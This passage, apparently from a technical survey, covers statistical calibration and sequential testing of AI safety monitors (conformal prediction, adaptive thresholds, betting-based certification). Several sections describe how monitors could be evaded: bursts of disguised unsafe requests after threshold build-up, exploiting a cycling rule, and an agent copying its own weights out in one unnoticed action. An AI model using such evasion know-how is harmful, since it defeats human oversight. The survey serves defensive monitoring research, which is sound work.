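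They tested this on a small neural network trained on clean images of handwritten digits. They fed it distorted digits in batches of 50 and counted a rise of ten percentage points in its error rate as harmful. Over 50 runs for each distortion, only "translate" consistently led to a warning. It moves the digit within the image, a change a human reader would hardly notice. In a second test, on photographs with three densities of artificial fog, the model gave sets of possible labels, calibrated to leave out the true label at most 10% of the time. A five-point drop in coverage counted as harmful, and only the densest fog consistently caused a drop that large.

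Later work poses the problem the same way. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) treats a harmful shift as a change to locate in time, and shows that the expected detection delay is shorter when loss rises more. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) again tests the average risk since deployment against the original risk.

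That average can hide a recent problem. If a monitor catches 1,000 unsafe cases in a row and then starts missing 15%, its average miss rate reaches a 5% target only after another 500 unsafe cases. Until then, the average is within target, so a warning would count as a false alarm. When the data drift, the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas also assumes that cases are independent, an assumption that attackers who learn from their failures would violate.

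Timans and colleagues therefore test a stricter hypothesis, that the risk given the past is at most α at every step. This hypothesis becomes false as soon as the monitor gets worse, and it allows any dependence between cases. They compared their betting test with the obvious alternative of warning whenever the average recent loss exceeds the target. Both the target and the permitted false-warning rate were 10%. The first task was to recognise photographs unlike those in the training data, as their share increased in steps. In the other two, the model predicted land use from satellite images taken over several years and the wear of a ship's turbine. They tested about a hundred thresholds per task, each in 50 runs. The table shows the results when each method used the last 50 steps.

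| Task | Average delay, recent losses | Thresholds with too many false warnings | Average delay, betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar photographs | 77 steps | 71% | 349 steps |
| Satellite images | 101 steps | 6% | 239 steps |
| Ship's turbine | 146 steps | 9% | 394 steps |

The betting test gave no false warnings at any threshold in any run. The guarantee allows them in up to 10% of runs, so the test was more cautious than necessary, which explains some of its long delay. Labelling ten photographs per step instead of one reduced the delay from 349 steps to 176, but increased the number of labels from 349 to 1,760. The guarantee also applies to each threshold separately, so it does not cover the choice of an operator who watches a hundred thresholds and picks one that has not yet triggered a warning.

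### Replacing labels with predicted errors

All these tests need labels. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) adapted the Podkopaev–Ramdas procedure to settings such as credit scoring, where the true outcome may not be known for years. They trained a second model to predict the first model's errors and used its predictions in place of the labels.

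Averaging the predicted errors works badly because the second model is usually inaccurate. In the experiments, it typically explained less than 30% of the variation in the true errors. But it can still rank cases roughly from low error to high. The method therefore uses labelled data to choose a cut-off above which a predicted error usually means a large true error, then tracks the share of deployment cases above it.

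In more than 7,000 artificial shifts on four datasets, this method detected 83% of the shifts that the same test would have flagged with true labels, and 11% of its warnings were false. Averaging the predicted errors detected 67%, and 41% of its warnings were false. In a harder test on US census data, models trained to predict income in one state in 2014 were applied to other states and later years. This method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, with about 2% of its warnings false, while averaging detected 1%.

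The limit on false warnings now depends on the assumption that cases with a small true error but a high predicted one don't become more common after deployment. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations in realistic data. For an AI monitor, failing to warn is more serious than a false warning. The second model has to detect the episodes that the first one misses, but an attacker may find a new way to hide from both. The share of cases above the cut-off then doesn't change, so the test gives no warning even though misses are increasing.

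### Testing whether the data have changed

Another family of tests uses the same betting argument to test whether the data are exchangeable. If they are, each new score is equally likely to take any rank among the earlier ones, and the ranks are independent of each other, as in online conformal prediction. These ranks, with ties broken at random and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, are called conformal p-values.

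A gambler can bet that these values won't be evenly spread. Someone who expects low values might multiply the wealth by 1.5 − p each time, so that p = 0.1 gives a factor of 1.4 and p = 0.9 gives 0.6. If the values are evenly spread, the average factor is exactly 1 and Ville's inequality applies as before. The resulting wealth is a conformal test martingale, a tool that Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed from 2003. (A martingale is a process whose expected next value equals its present one.)

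The two hypotheses lead to very different warnings:

| | "The miss rate is at most α" | "The data are exchangeable" |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Labelled unsafe cases | Any scores, labelled or not |
| A justified warning means | The monitor misses too often | Something has changed |
| Allowed without a warning | Drift, dependence and adaptive attacks, if the miss rate stays within target | Any miss rate, however high, if it doesn't change |

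A monitor that has missed half of all unsafe episodes since its first day satisfies the second hypothesis, but a wave of homework questions at the start of the school year violates it without affecting misses. A test on unlabelled scores can also fail to detect the changes that matter most. The disguise in the first section affected only 60 of the 10,000 episodes a week, too few to change the overall pattern of scores much.

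In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) tried to make such tests ignore harmless changes. One test monitors the inputs alone. When the mix of inputs changes, the system estimates the shift and reweights the old cases, as in the 2019 method for known shifts. The main test then checks the broader hypothesis that the estimated weights are right and the relation between inputs and labels is unchanged. A warning from this test means the system could not adapt. If the input test has also raised a warning, the likely cause is unfamiliar inputs. Otherwise, the same inputs probably now have different labels.

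The researchers used data from a survey of medical spending and, after 500 of 3,000 test cases, made a harmless change that did not lower the model's coverage. The ordinary conformal test martingale gave a warning anyway. The weighted version did not, and its prediction intervals became narrower. On photographs, the weighted version gave no warning for mild or moderate changes in brightness, only for the strongest.

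They also measured how quickly the tests detected harmful changes in the relation between inputs and labels. With the false-warning probability limited to 1%, *WATCH* took 116 to 190 cases on average on three datasets, and the Podkopaev–Ramdas test took 537 to 803. The comparison somewhat favors *WATCH*, since it may react to any change it can't account for, while the other test must first establish that the risk has risen. When both methods restarted their tests to look for a recent change, the gap almost disappeared on two datasets (102 cases against 111, and 156 against 154) and narrowed to 143 against 193 on the third.

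The first four versions of the paper omitted a condition that its central theorem, on the independence of weighted p-values, requires. Prinster and colleagues later published a counterexample with three observations and added the condition that each new case may depend on which values came before, but not on their order. They note that their experiments satisfy it. An attacker who changes tactics after the latest failure would violate this condition.

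### 135 warnings in 135 runs

Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that exchangeability is hard to justify for any deployed language model, because users adapt to earlier answers, tools feed their results back into the conversation, and developers update the model. Xie recommends testing continuously for changes in behaviour and suspending old calibration guarantees when a test signals a change.

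Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, measured what happens when a test for exchangeability runs on data that are not exchangeable. Their system used three pretrained models to forecast quantities such as electricity use, road traffic and weather, and a Kalman filter corrected the forecasts using recent errors. They did not study AI monitors. They computed a conformal test martingale from the filter's errors. Each time its wealth reached 20, the system issued a warning, reset the wealth to 1 and made the filter adapt more aggressively for a while. They fixed the set-up and the criteria for success before running anything.

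All 135 runs on clean real data produced warnings, between 18 and 1,340 per run. If the guarantee had applied, at most about 7 of the runs should have produced any. In the full version of the system, the first warning typically came after about 460 steps.

On artificial exchangeable scores, the same code gave a warning in at most 1 of 60 runs, so the software was not at fault. Han and Qu then ran the complete system on artificial data with random noise but no drift, and all 60 runs produced warnings because the system's own adaptation had made its scores non-exchangeable. Two tests designed to look for recent changes did no better on the real data, giving warnings in all 135 runs.

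The automatic response to the warnings did serious damage, whereas the warnings alone would only have been a nuisance. During a disturbance in the weather data, the test gave a warning every five to ten steps, which kept the filter in its aggressive mode. With one forecasting model, the peak squared error was about twelve times what it was without the test. With the other two, the forecasts diverged in all six runs. Han and Qu traced the divergence to the part of the response that partially reset the filter's estimate of its uncertainty. The most useful component was a simple limit on how far a single outlier could move the filter, and that limit needs no statistical guarantee.

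This result does not count against the betting test for the miss rate, because that test's hypothesis allows dependent data and a monitor that changes as it runs. But the test can also give false warnings, and Ville's inequality doesn't limit the losses from acting on them. Han and Qu conclude that the missing piece is a response whose losses stay bounded when the warning is wrong. Sending more episodes to human reviewers for a week is one such response. Automatically retraining the monitor on its latest cases may not be, especially if an attacker supplied some of them.

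## 2024 to 2026: right on average, wrong at a given moment

Even if a monitor has missed 1% of unsafe episodes over the past year and no test has given a warning, the operator doesn't know how likely the monitor is to miss the next one. A threshold that is about right on every case produces a 1% miss rate, but so can one that is far too low most of the time and far too high the rest.

### A rule that ignores the scores

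The extreme case is the monitor from the section on step sizes that ignores its scores. It flags everything until it has caught 99 unsafe cases, then flags nothing until it has missed one, and repeats. On every possible sequence, its number of misses stays within one of the permitted 1% of unsafe cases. Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) with a step size of γ = 0.005 can exceed the permitted number by as many as 201, so the useless monitor does better by the long-run standard.

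Anyone who works out the cycle can get an attack through while the alarms are off. Randomising removes that weakness. If the monitor flags each episode with probability 99%, whatever its score, every unsafe episode has a 1% chance of getting through. This guarantee holds for each episode, but the monitor also raises a false alarm on 99% of safe episodes.

The objection is older than ACI. *Online Multivalid Learning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, January 2021) raised it against guarantees that cover only the overall average. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) applied it to ACI and called such a rule "cheating".

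*Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (Liang, Ren and Chen, 2026) uses a measure that distinguishes this rule from a good one. It takes the distance between the actual probability of an error and the target at each step, so deviations above and below the target cannot cancel. For the cycling monitor, the distance is 1 percentage point while it flags everything and 99 points while it flags nothing, which averages 1.98 points. If the average distance shrinks to zero, the long-run error rate must be right, but the reverse does not hold. At a low target, the measure hardly penalises excessive caution, since a monitor that always flags everything is only 1 point off.

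### The right rate in every group and at every threshold

Gupta and colleagues proposed requiring the right error rate within each part of the record as well as overall. This would rule out a monitor that meets a 5% target but misses every request in a rare cipher, as in the first section. A multivalid method has the right error rate in every group listed in advance and at each threshold level. The cycling monitor fails the second requirement because it misses nothing when τ is at its lowest and everything when τ is at its highest.

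Their algorithm for prediction intervals was too slow for practical use. Bastani and colleagues replaced it with a fast one, MVP (MultiValid Prediction). Applied to a monitor, MVP would divide the range of τ into bands, say 40, and keep a running count of excess misses for every combination of group and band. When an episode arrives, MVP combines the counts for the groups it belongs to, to determine whether the monitor has missed too often or too rarely in each band. If it has missed too often in every band, MVP sets τ to 0, and if too rarely in every band, MVP sets τ to 1. Otherwise, MVP finds two neighbouring bands with opposite errors and sets τ at the border between them, just to one side or the other at random. The two positions are so close that the chance of a miss is practically the same at both, so MVP can weight the random choice to make the expected effects on the two bands' errors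 cancel.

The proof assumes that scores do not pile up on a single value, which an operator can ensure by adding a little noise. For n cases in a group and band, the error shrinks roughly as 1/√n, the best possible rate. But the constants are so large that, with 40 bands and one group, the theorem guarantees a margin of one percentage point in a band only after more than 100 million unsafe cases there. Bastani and colleagues believe that much of this comes from their proof rather than the algorithm. In a simulation with 20 overlapping groups and 20,000 data points, MVP came close to its 90% coverage target in every group.

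They also compared MVP with ACI on the volatility of one company's shares, a task taken from the 2021 paper. They defined 20 overlapping groups of trading days (every day, every second day, every third day and so on) and added noise that differed between groups. ACI's coverage was very close to 90% over all days but fell short in most of the other groups, by as much as 10 to 20 percentage points. MVP's coverage was close to 90% in all of them.

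In a harsher test, both methods received 5,283 scores that rose steadily from 0 to 0.5. For a monitor, this corresponds to an attacker whose every prompt looks slightly more innocent than the last. ACI in its original form sets its intervals from past scores, which were always too low. It therefore gave the widest possible interval on most steps and made an error on most of the others, much like the cycling monitor. Its intervals averaged 1.839 in width out of a possible 2, compared with 0.526 for MVP. This failure is specific to the original form of ACI. A rule that moves the threshold directly, with the same step size of 0.005, would have needed about 100 extra errors to follow the scores, for an error rate of about 12% against the 10% target.

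Ramalingam and colleagues later found a simpler way to control each group's error rate. They keep one adjustable number per group and set the threshold for each case by adding the numbers for the groups it belongs to. After each case, they update these numbers as ACI updates τ, so each number equals its group's excess errors times the step size. The telescoping argument then applies to each group separately, as long as the numbers stay small. They prove that the numbers grow no faster than the square root of the number of steps, and in the experiments the growth was much slower. The method also reached its target rates faster than MVP.

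Both methods must identify an episode's groups before setting the threshold. An operator can define groups by language, tool or account type, but can't define one for a disguise that nobody has invented yet. Within each group, the guarantee still holds only on average over many cases.

### Why no threshold is safe for the next episode

Suppose τ is 0.15, as it was at the end of the ten-case example. If anyone can write an unsafe prompt that scores below 0.15, that prompt may arrive next, and if it does, the monitor is certain to miss it. Past data cannot rule this out, because without assumptions nothing connects the next episode to the earlier ones. Lowering τ to 0.01 may make such a prompt harder to find, but the problem remains until τ reaches 0 and the monitor flags everything. Randomising does not help much, because the monitor would have to flag even harmless-looking episodes 99% of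 the time.

One solution is a monitor whose score never falls below some positive value on an unsafe episode. Red-teaming might support the claim that a monitor has this property, but calibration cannot establish it. The alternative is to limit how much the data can change. If a fixed threshold misses 1% of unsafe cases and a share ε of those cases is replaced by arbitrary new ones, the miss rate can rise to (1 − ε) · 1% + ε, which is 10.9% when ε = 10%. Keeping the miss rate below 2% requires that no more than about 1% of the unsafe cases change.

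Liang and colleagues prove a limit that holds even without an attacker. They assume that cases are independent and that their distribution changes abruptly at K unknown moments. For any method that sets its threshold from past scores, the distances between the error probability and its target can add up to the order of √((K + 1)T) over T steps. If the distribution changes every 1,000 unsafe cases, the average distance can stay at around 3 percentage points, up to a constant factor, however long the monitor runs.

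The paper's own method, DriftOCP, matches this limit up to logarithmic factors. It works in rounds, each three times as long as the one before, and sets each round's threshold from the previous round's scores. Within a round, it checks every stretch of cases ending at the current one, and restarts with short rounds if any stretch has too many or too few errors to be due to chance. The theorem uses a very cautious cutoff for this test. With a 1% target, the monitor would have to miss more than 5,000 unsafe cases in one stretch for the misses to trigger a restart, so a practical version would need a lower cutoff.

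### A burst of misses within the average

The constant-step rule can leave τ at a dangerous level without ever exceeding its target miss rate. With α = 1% and γ = 0.005, each catch raises τ by 0.00005 and each miss lowers it by 0.00495. Suppose τ starts at 0, the first 20,000 unsafe cases are blatant requests that all score 1, and the next few hundred are well disguised and score 0.001.

| Unsafe cases so far | Misses so far | Miss rate so far | Threshold τ | Next disguised case |
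|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 | caught |
| 20,000 | 0 | 0% | 1 | missed |
| 20,100 | 100 | 0.50% | 0.505 | missed |
| 20,202 | 202 | 1.00% | 0.0001 | caught |

The monitor misses 202 cases in a row, yet the miss rate never goes above 1%. During the burst, the monitor's chance of missing the next disguised request is 100%. At 200 unsafe cases a week, the build-up takes almost two years. At 1,000 a day, it takes 20 days, and an attacker with a script could then send the 202 disguised requests in one afternoon. A long period of clumsy misuse produces the same build-up without an attacker. The ceiling on τ and the miscoverage counter, both described in the 2022 section, shorten these runs of misses but do not rule them out.

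A stricter limit on total misses would not prevent the burst in the table. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (Liu, 2026) studies methods whose error count may never exceed αt, rounded down, after any number t of cases. Liu's example is a factory that predicts faults and must correct every omission at once, with a budget for one more correction every ten parts. An operator whose staff can handle only a limited number of missed incidents is in a similar position. With a 1% target, a monitor under this limit must flag everything until it has caught 99 unsafe cases. After 20,000 catches, however, the limit allows 200 misses, rising to 202 after 202 more cases, so the burst stays within it. Liu notes that the limit does not imply the right error rate over a moving window or under particular conditions.

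### Constant steps and shrinking steps

The burst depended on cases arriving in a convenient order. Angelopoulos and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on decaying step sizes, showed that a constant step size causes trouble even when cases are drawn independently from one unchanging distribution. If the score function is fixed and α is rational, the current threshold's coverage, meaning the probability that it gets a fresh case right, equals 0 infinitely often and 1 infinitely often. The monitor therefore keeps returning to a threshold at which it misses every unsafe case, and to one at which it flags everything.

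The proof relies on chance runs of catches and misses. With a constant step, a fixed number of catches in a row moves τ from anywhere in its range past the top, and a fixed number of misses in a row moves it past the bottom. In an infinite sequence of independent cases, every such run with a nonzero probability will eventually occur.

"Eventually" can be a very long time, though. With γ = 0.1 and α = 5%, τ rises from 0.40 to 1 after 120 catches in a row. If the chance of a miss starts at α and grows as τ rises, such a run has a probability of at most 0.2%, so an operator might well see one. With γ = 0.005 and α = 1%, the same rise takes 12,000 catches in a row, and the probability is below 10⁻⁵². When steps are small and the data are stable, the practical problem is that τ constantly moves a little around the right threshold, while large excursions require a change in the cases.

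Angelopoulos and colleagues reduce the movement of the threshold τ by shrinking the steps over time. They replace γ with a sequence of step sizes η(t) whose sum is infinite, so that τ can reach the right threshold from any starting point, and whose squares have a finite sum, so that the random movement dies out. Steps proportional to t^(−0.6) meet both conditions. If the data are independent draws from one distribution and exactly one threshold gives the target rate, τ converges to that threshold with probability 1. If the scores also have a continuous distribution, the chance of a miss at each moment converges to α.

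A long-run guarantee for arbitrary sequences survives in weaker form. If the steps never increase and scores lie between 0 and 1, the miss rate after N unsafe cases is within

(1 + η(1)) / (N · η(N))

of the target. For η(t) = t^(−0.6), this is 2/N^0.4, or 5 percentage points after 10,000 unsafe cases. Guaranteeing a margin of one point takes about 566,000 cases, compared with 20,100 for a constant step of 0.005.

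Small steps also make the monitor slow to respond when the data change. After 100,000 unsafe cases, the step has shrunk to 0.001. If a shift then requires lowering the threshold by 0.3, the monitor misses about 300 unsafe cases while it adjusts, compared with about 60 with the constant step. The operator can increase the step again after a suspected shift. A second theorem shows that the long-run error still goes to zero if these resets are rare enough and the step does not shrink too fast between them.

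The researchers compared a constant step of 0.05 with a step that shrinks as t^(−0.6), targeting 90% coverage. They used electricity demand in New South Wales and 45,000 shuffled ImageNet photographs, and estimated the coverage of each threshold on held-out data from the same source. Long-run coverage was nearly identical for both methods, but coverage at a given moment kept oscillating with the constant step and stayed close to 90% with the shrinking one. This happened even on the photographs, where there was no distribution shift.

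Coverage averaged over a moving window of 1,000 steps was steadier with the constant step, which gave the opposite impression. Angelopoulos and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection. After several errors in a row, which will happen by chance even with a perfect threshold, the constant-step method gives a very wide interval, which ensures that the next step is a success. An operator who checks a monitor only by its miss rate over recent windows would therefore prefer the constant step, even though its threshold is less stable.

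A larger comparison used about 3,000 time series from the M4 forecasting collection. It included DtACI, the 2022 method that runs several step sizes in parallel, and a version of the shrinking step that resets after 10 errors or 30 successes in a row.

| Method | Coverage (target 90%) | Squared error of the threshold, relative to the variance of the scores | Steps with an infinitely wide interval |
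|---|---|---|---|
| Constant step | 90.2% | 2.92 | 1.1% |
| Shrinking step | 90.0% | 2.37 | 0.7% |
| Shrinking step with resets | 88.5% | 1.97 | 0.5% |
| DtACI | 89.5% | 5.44 | 3.7% |

The version with resets had the most accurate threshold but the lowest coverage. For a monitor, that coverage would mean a miss rate of 11.5% instead of the requested 10%. The trigger for resets would also need to change at a 1% target, because a monitor working exactly as intended would have caught all of the last 30 unsafe cases about 74% of the time.

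### The point at which control begins to cost

Gui and colleagues asked in November 2026 how tightly a method can control its long-run error rate before its individual decisions suffer. They require the error rate after T steps to stay within κ/T^β of the target α on every sequence, where κ is a constant and β, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the margin shrinks. The number of errors may then differ from αT by up to κ · T^(1−β). The damage is again the number of disagreements with the ideal predictor on stable data, which are steps where only one of the two makes an error.

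The smallest disagreement that any method can guarantee grows as T^max(1/2, β). When β is at most 1/2, it grows as √T, which is unavoidable when learning the right threshold from data, so the long-run guarantee adds nothing to the rate. When β is above 1/2, the guarantee determines the rate, which is T^β. Gui and colleagues call the change at 1/2 a phase transition.

It happens there because the ideal predictor's error count varies by chance, typically by about √(α(1−α)T). If the permitted range is much wider than that, the ideal predictor rarely leaves it, so a method that copies the ideal predictor seldom has to intervene. If the range is narrower, the method has to keep intervening. Over n steps, the ideal count drifts by about √n, so in a block of roughly T^(2−2β) steps the drift exceeds the permitted T^(1−β). Each block then forces about T^(1−β) disagreements with the ideal predictor,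 and there are about T^(2β−1) blocks, so the total is about T^β.

The table applies this to a monitor with a 1% target, κ = 2 and 100,000 unsafe cases. The last column shows ACI with steps that shrink as fast as the same guarantee allows (for β = 1, they cannot shrink).

| β | Excess misses allowed | Highest miss rate allowed | Growth of disagreement, best method | Growth of disagreement, ACI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
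| 0.3 | 6,325 | 7.3% | T^0.5 | T^0.65 |
| 0.5 | 632 | 1.6% | T^0.5 | T^0.75 |
| 0.7 | 63 | 1.06% | T^0.7 | T^0.85 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.002% | T | T |

Between 0 and 1, ACI is always worse than necessary because it moves its threshold after every case. Truncation, the method from the 2022 section, attains the best rate. It uses the ordinary calibrated threshold unless the next case could take the count of misses outside its limits, in which case it flags everything at the upper limit and nothing at the lower one. The calibration still uses every case, including those where truncation overrode the threshold.

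In simulations of 250,000 steps, repeated 500 times, truncation with β = 0.3 added almost no disagreement beyond that of ordinary calibration. With β = 0.7, the added disagreement grew at about the predicted rate. ACI accumulated disagreement faster than truncation at all three values of β tested.

With only an upper limit on misses, the transition disappears, because disagreement then need not grow faster than √T, however tight the limit. Liu measures how much an upper limit enlarges the prediction sets, which for a monitor roughly means extra false alarms. A hard limit of αt errors enlarges the sets even when the data distribution is fully known. Under certain regularity conditions, the smallest achievable total increase grows as log T if only the total at a known end date matters, and as T^(1/3) if the expected total has to be low at every date along the way. The T^(1/3) rate comes from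 keeping a reserve of unused errors. A reserve of size G adds about G to the total set size, and the corrections that protect it add about T/G², so the sum is lowest when G is about T^(1/3). For 100,000 cases, that is a reserve of roughly 50 misses, up to a constant.

These overheads are low because the data are stable. After a lasting shift, the calibrated threshold is out of date, and truncation starts to behave like the rule that ignores the scores. Suppose the old threshold misses 20% of unsafe cases and the monitor has used up its allowance at a 1% target. It then has to flag everything until about 95 unsafe cases have arrived. It returns to the old threshold for about five more, misses one and starts again. This cycle continues until enough new cases have entered the calibration set. Gui and colleagues list adapting to drift at each moment while keeping the long-run limit as an open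 question.

### From misses to harm

Suppose a company's AI agents attempt 100,000 unsafe actions, and the operator eventually learns of every one. With α = 1% and γ = 0.005, the bound that Gibbs and Candès introduced, applied to the threshold itself, allows at most

0.01 × 100,000 + 1.005/0.005 = 1,201 misses.

If no missed action can do more than $500 of damage, the total damage is at most $600,500, whatever the agents do and in whatever order. An operator can plan around this limit when harms are frequent, small and repairable, such as spam or minor fraud. But the limit grows with the number of unsafe actions attempted, which an attacker may be able to choose. A million attempts would allow 10,201 misses.

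The bound is much less informative about timing. Almost all 1,201 misses could come in six bursts of about 200. An incident team that can handle two misses a day could keep up if the misses were spread evenly over two years, but not if 200 came in one afternoon.

A bigger problem is that the guarantee counts all misses equally, however severe. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 unsafe actions would be catastrophic. If the monitor missed actions at random, it would miss about one of these. But the catastrophic actions may also be the best disguised, and because the guarantee allows up to 1,201 misses, the monitor could miss all 100 without violating it. A bound on total harm must therefore allow for 100 catastrophes.

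For some harms a single miss is enough, for instance if an agent needs only one unnoticed action to copy its own weights to an outside server. If each unsafe action had an independent 1% chance of being missed, the chance of at least one miss in 300 would be about 95% (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The long-run guarantee gives no such probability, and it is compatible with either no misses or about 200 over those 300 actions.

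To have a 99% chance of no misses in 300 independent attempts, the monitor could miss only about one unsafe action in 30,000. Calibrating a fixed threshold to that rate takes about 30,000 unsafe cases with no misses, and future cases would have to resemble them. Setting α to 1/30,000 in the adaptive rule hardly helps, because the 201 excess misses come from the step size, not the target. Liu's hard limit would rule out any miss in the first 29,999 unsafe cases, but only by keeping τ at 0 and flagging everything until they had passed.

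## 2024 to 2026: thresholds certified at all times

An adaptive rule has to miss unsafe cases before it can detect that its threshold is too high. With the methods in this section, the monitor instead starts by flagging everything, and it may use a higher threshold only after labelled cases have shown that threshold to be safe. These methods use the betting argument of e-value monitoring, but the bet is now that a threshold is good enough, not that it is too lax. *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro, 2024) gave the basic method, which runs one such bet for every candidate threshold.

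### One account for each threshold

Let α be the highest acceptable miss rate, and δ the acceptable probability of ever using a threshold whose miss rate is above α. Applied to a monitor, the method has four steps:

1. Choose a grid of candidate thresholds, such as 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, and open an account for each with a wealth of 1. Set τ to 0.
2. When an episode turns out to be unsafe, compare its score with every candidate to see which of them would have missed it.
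3. Multiply each candidate's wealth by 1 + λ(α − miss), where miss is 1 or 0 and the bet λ lies between 0 and 1/(1−α). Choose λ before seeing the case.
4. Set τ to the highest candidate that has a wealth of at least 1/δ and below which every other candidate does too. If there is none, keep τ at 0. Then return to step 2.

With α = 1% and λ = 0.505, half the largest permitted bet, each catch adds about 0.5% to a candidate threshold's wealth and each miss halves it, so one miss cancels about 138 catches. For δ = 5%, a candidate is certified when its wealth reaches 20.

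The proof needs only one of the accounts. Suppose the cases are independent draws from one source, and 0.43 is the lowest candidate whose miss rate is above α. Higher candidates miss everything that 0.43 misses, so they are unsafe too. By step 4, the monitor can't use 0.43 or any higher candidate until the account for 0.43 reaches 1/δ. The expected factor in step 3 is below 1 at 0.43, so by Ville's inequality the probability that the account ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ, whatever the size of the grid.

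Certification takes longer when a candidate threshold's miss rate is only slightly below the target. The figures in the table are ln 20 divided by the average growth in log wealth per case, with α = 1% and δ = 5%.

| True miss rate of the candidate | Best fixed bet λ | Unsafe cases needed | Time at 200 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.01 | 299 | 1.5 weeks |
| 0.1% | 0.91 | about 445 | about 2 weeks |
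| 0.5% | 0.51 | about 1,940 | about 10 weeks |
| 0.8% | 0.20 | about 13,800 | about 16 months |

No method can do much better than the first row, because a threshold with a miss rate of exactly 1% still has a 5% chance of catching 298 unsafe cases in a row. Until the procedure certifies a threshold, the monitor flags everything, producing about 15,000 alarms in total at 10,000 episodes a week. An operator can avoid the wait by running the procedure on labelled cases before deployment, if those cases come from the same source as the later ones.

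### The promise beside that of ACI

The certified method promises that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the miss rate of the threshold in use is at most α at every moment. Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) makes a different promise:

| | ACI | Certified thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| What is averaged | The misses that have occurred so far, under all the thresholds used | The cases the source could produce next, under the threshold in use now |
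| What may fail | Nothing, but the bound is loose at first | With probability up to δ, the threshold is too high at some point |
| Early on | Up to 201 misses beyond the permitted 1% (γ = 0.005) | No misses, but the monitor flags everything for at least 299 unsafe cases |
| Assumption about shift | None | No shift, in the basic version |

The certified method tests each threshold separately, so a strict period can't make up for a lax one. The monitor that ignores its scores and alternates between flagging everything and flagging nothing would therefore fail the test. If the certificate is correct and the next unsafe episode is a fresh draw from the same source, the chance of missing it is at most α. ACI does not guarantee such a limit for a single episode.

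The assumption about shift is the weak point. Suppose τ = 0.40 has caught 20,000 unsafe cases in a row, with λ fixed at 0.505, when an attacker finds a disguise that scores 0.35. The account for 0.40 has so much wealth by then that it falls below 20 only after 142 misses in a row. The burst in the similar ACI example in the previous section lasted 202 misses. If the method never withdraws a certificate, the misses can continue indefinitely.

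An operator can combine the two approaches by using the certified threshold as the ceiling in the capped adaptive rule from the 2022 section. The ceiling can only lower τ, so the miss rate stays within the certified limit while the cases are stable, and the rule still bounds the total number of misses after a shift.

### Choosing which cases to label

Labelling every case is expensive, so Xu and colleagues let the operator label a random selection. The method sets the probability q of requesting each case's label based on the case itself. A labelled loss is weighted by 1/q, and an unlabelled case counts as zero loss. For example, if a case with a 10% chance of being labelled is labelled, its loss counts ten times. This weighting makes the loss correct on average.

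With these weights, the gambler must bet less, because one heavily weighted miss could otherwise make the wealth negative. With α = 1% and q never below 10%, the largest permitted bet falls from 1.01 to about 0.1. Certifying a threshold that has no misses then takes about 2,995 cases instead of 299. Labelling a tenth of those at random takes about 300 labels, so random selection doesn't reduce the number of labels needed here.

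Choosing carefully which cases to label reduces the number of labels needed. Xu and colleagues show that, to a good approximation, the labelling probability q should be proportional to the standard deviation of the loss given the input, so cases are labelled most often where the loss is hardest to predict. Using a model to predict the loss can also reduce the noise in the test. A poor prediction delays certification but does not affect the guarantee.

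They tested this on simulated data and ImageNet, with a 10% risk target, δ = 5% and enough labels for 30% of cases. For the same number of labels, the model-guided selections came closer to the best threshold than labelling every case or a random 30%. Fewer than 5% of runs ever used an unsafe threshold. All the data were independent draws from one distribution, and they left distribution shift to future work.

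Xu and colleagues average the loss over all cases. For a monitor, this would give misses per check, and even a switched-off monitor can meet a target for that rate if unsafe cases are rare enough. To certify the false-negative rate instead, the operator can update the accounts only on labelled unsafe cases. Each such case multiplies an account by 1 + λ(α − miss)/q, where the bet λ is at most (lowest q)/(1 − α).

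### A safety margin in place of bets

The betting method gives no simple formula for how many misses a threshold may have. Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*, supplied one. After n labelled unsafe cases, the operator uses the highest threshold whose observed miss rate is at most α minus a margin. For targets up to 50%, the margin is

1.44 · √(α(1−α) · h(n) / n), with h(n) = 2 ln(log₂(n/m) + 1) + ln(π²/(6δ)).

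Here m is the number of cases after which the margin first drops to α or below. Before that, the monitor flags everything. With α = 1% and δ = 5%, m is 718, more than twice the 299 cases that the boldest bet needs. The last column below shows how many misses ordinary conformal risk control would allow if the operator recalibrated with the same cases.

| Unsafe cases | Margin, in percentage points | Misses allowed | Misses allowed by conformal risk control |
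|---|---|---|---|
| 718 | 1.00 | 0 | 6 |
| 2,000 | 0.74 | 5 | 19 |
| 10,000 | 0.37 | 63 | 99 |
| 100,000 | 0.13 | 874 | 999 |

Hultberg and colleagues also prove that an operator who keeps recalibrating needs a margin of this order. If the margin shrinks faster than √(ln ln n / n), the true miss rate will exceed α at some point with probability 1, provided the miss rate varies continuously with the threshold near the threshold's correct value. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far the average of independent draws keeps straying from its expected value. The correction in ordinary conformal risk control shrinks as 1/n, and the stricter high-confidence version as 1/√n, so under both the miss rate eventually exceeds α. Their guarantees hold for a calibration set of one fixed size, not for every size that a growing set passes through.

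The formula assumes independent cases from one distribution. A second theorem allows the deployment cases to come from a different distribution, but the operator must know exactly how much more or less common each kind of case has become. Suppose disguised requests rise from 3% to 30% of unsafe traffic. Each disguised case in the calibration set then gets a weight of 10, and each of the others gets about 0.72. The margin in this theorem depends on the squared weights but not on how rare misses are. With a 1% target, the monitor would have to flag everything until the calibration set contained about 250,000 unsafe cases.

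### Counting only what gets through

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, consider a hospital that runs its own language model and keeps updating it. An automatic verifier marks each answer as acceptable or not, and the hospital's contract allows at most 5% of released answers to be unacceptable. For a monitor, the corresponding quantity is the false-omission rate, the share of let-through episodes that are unsafe.

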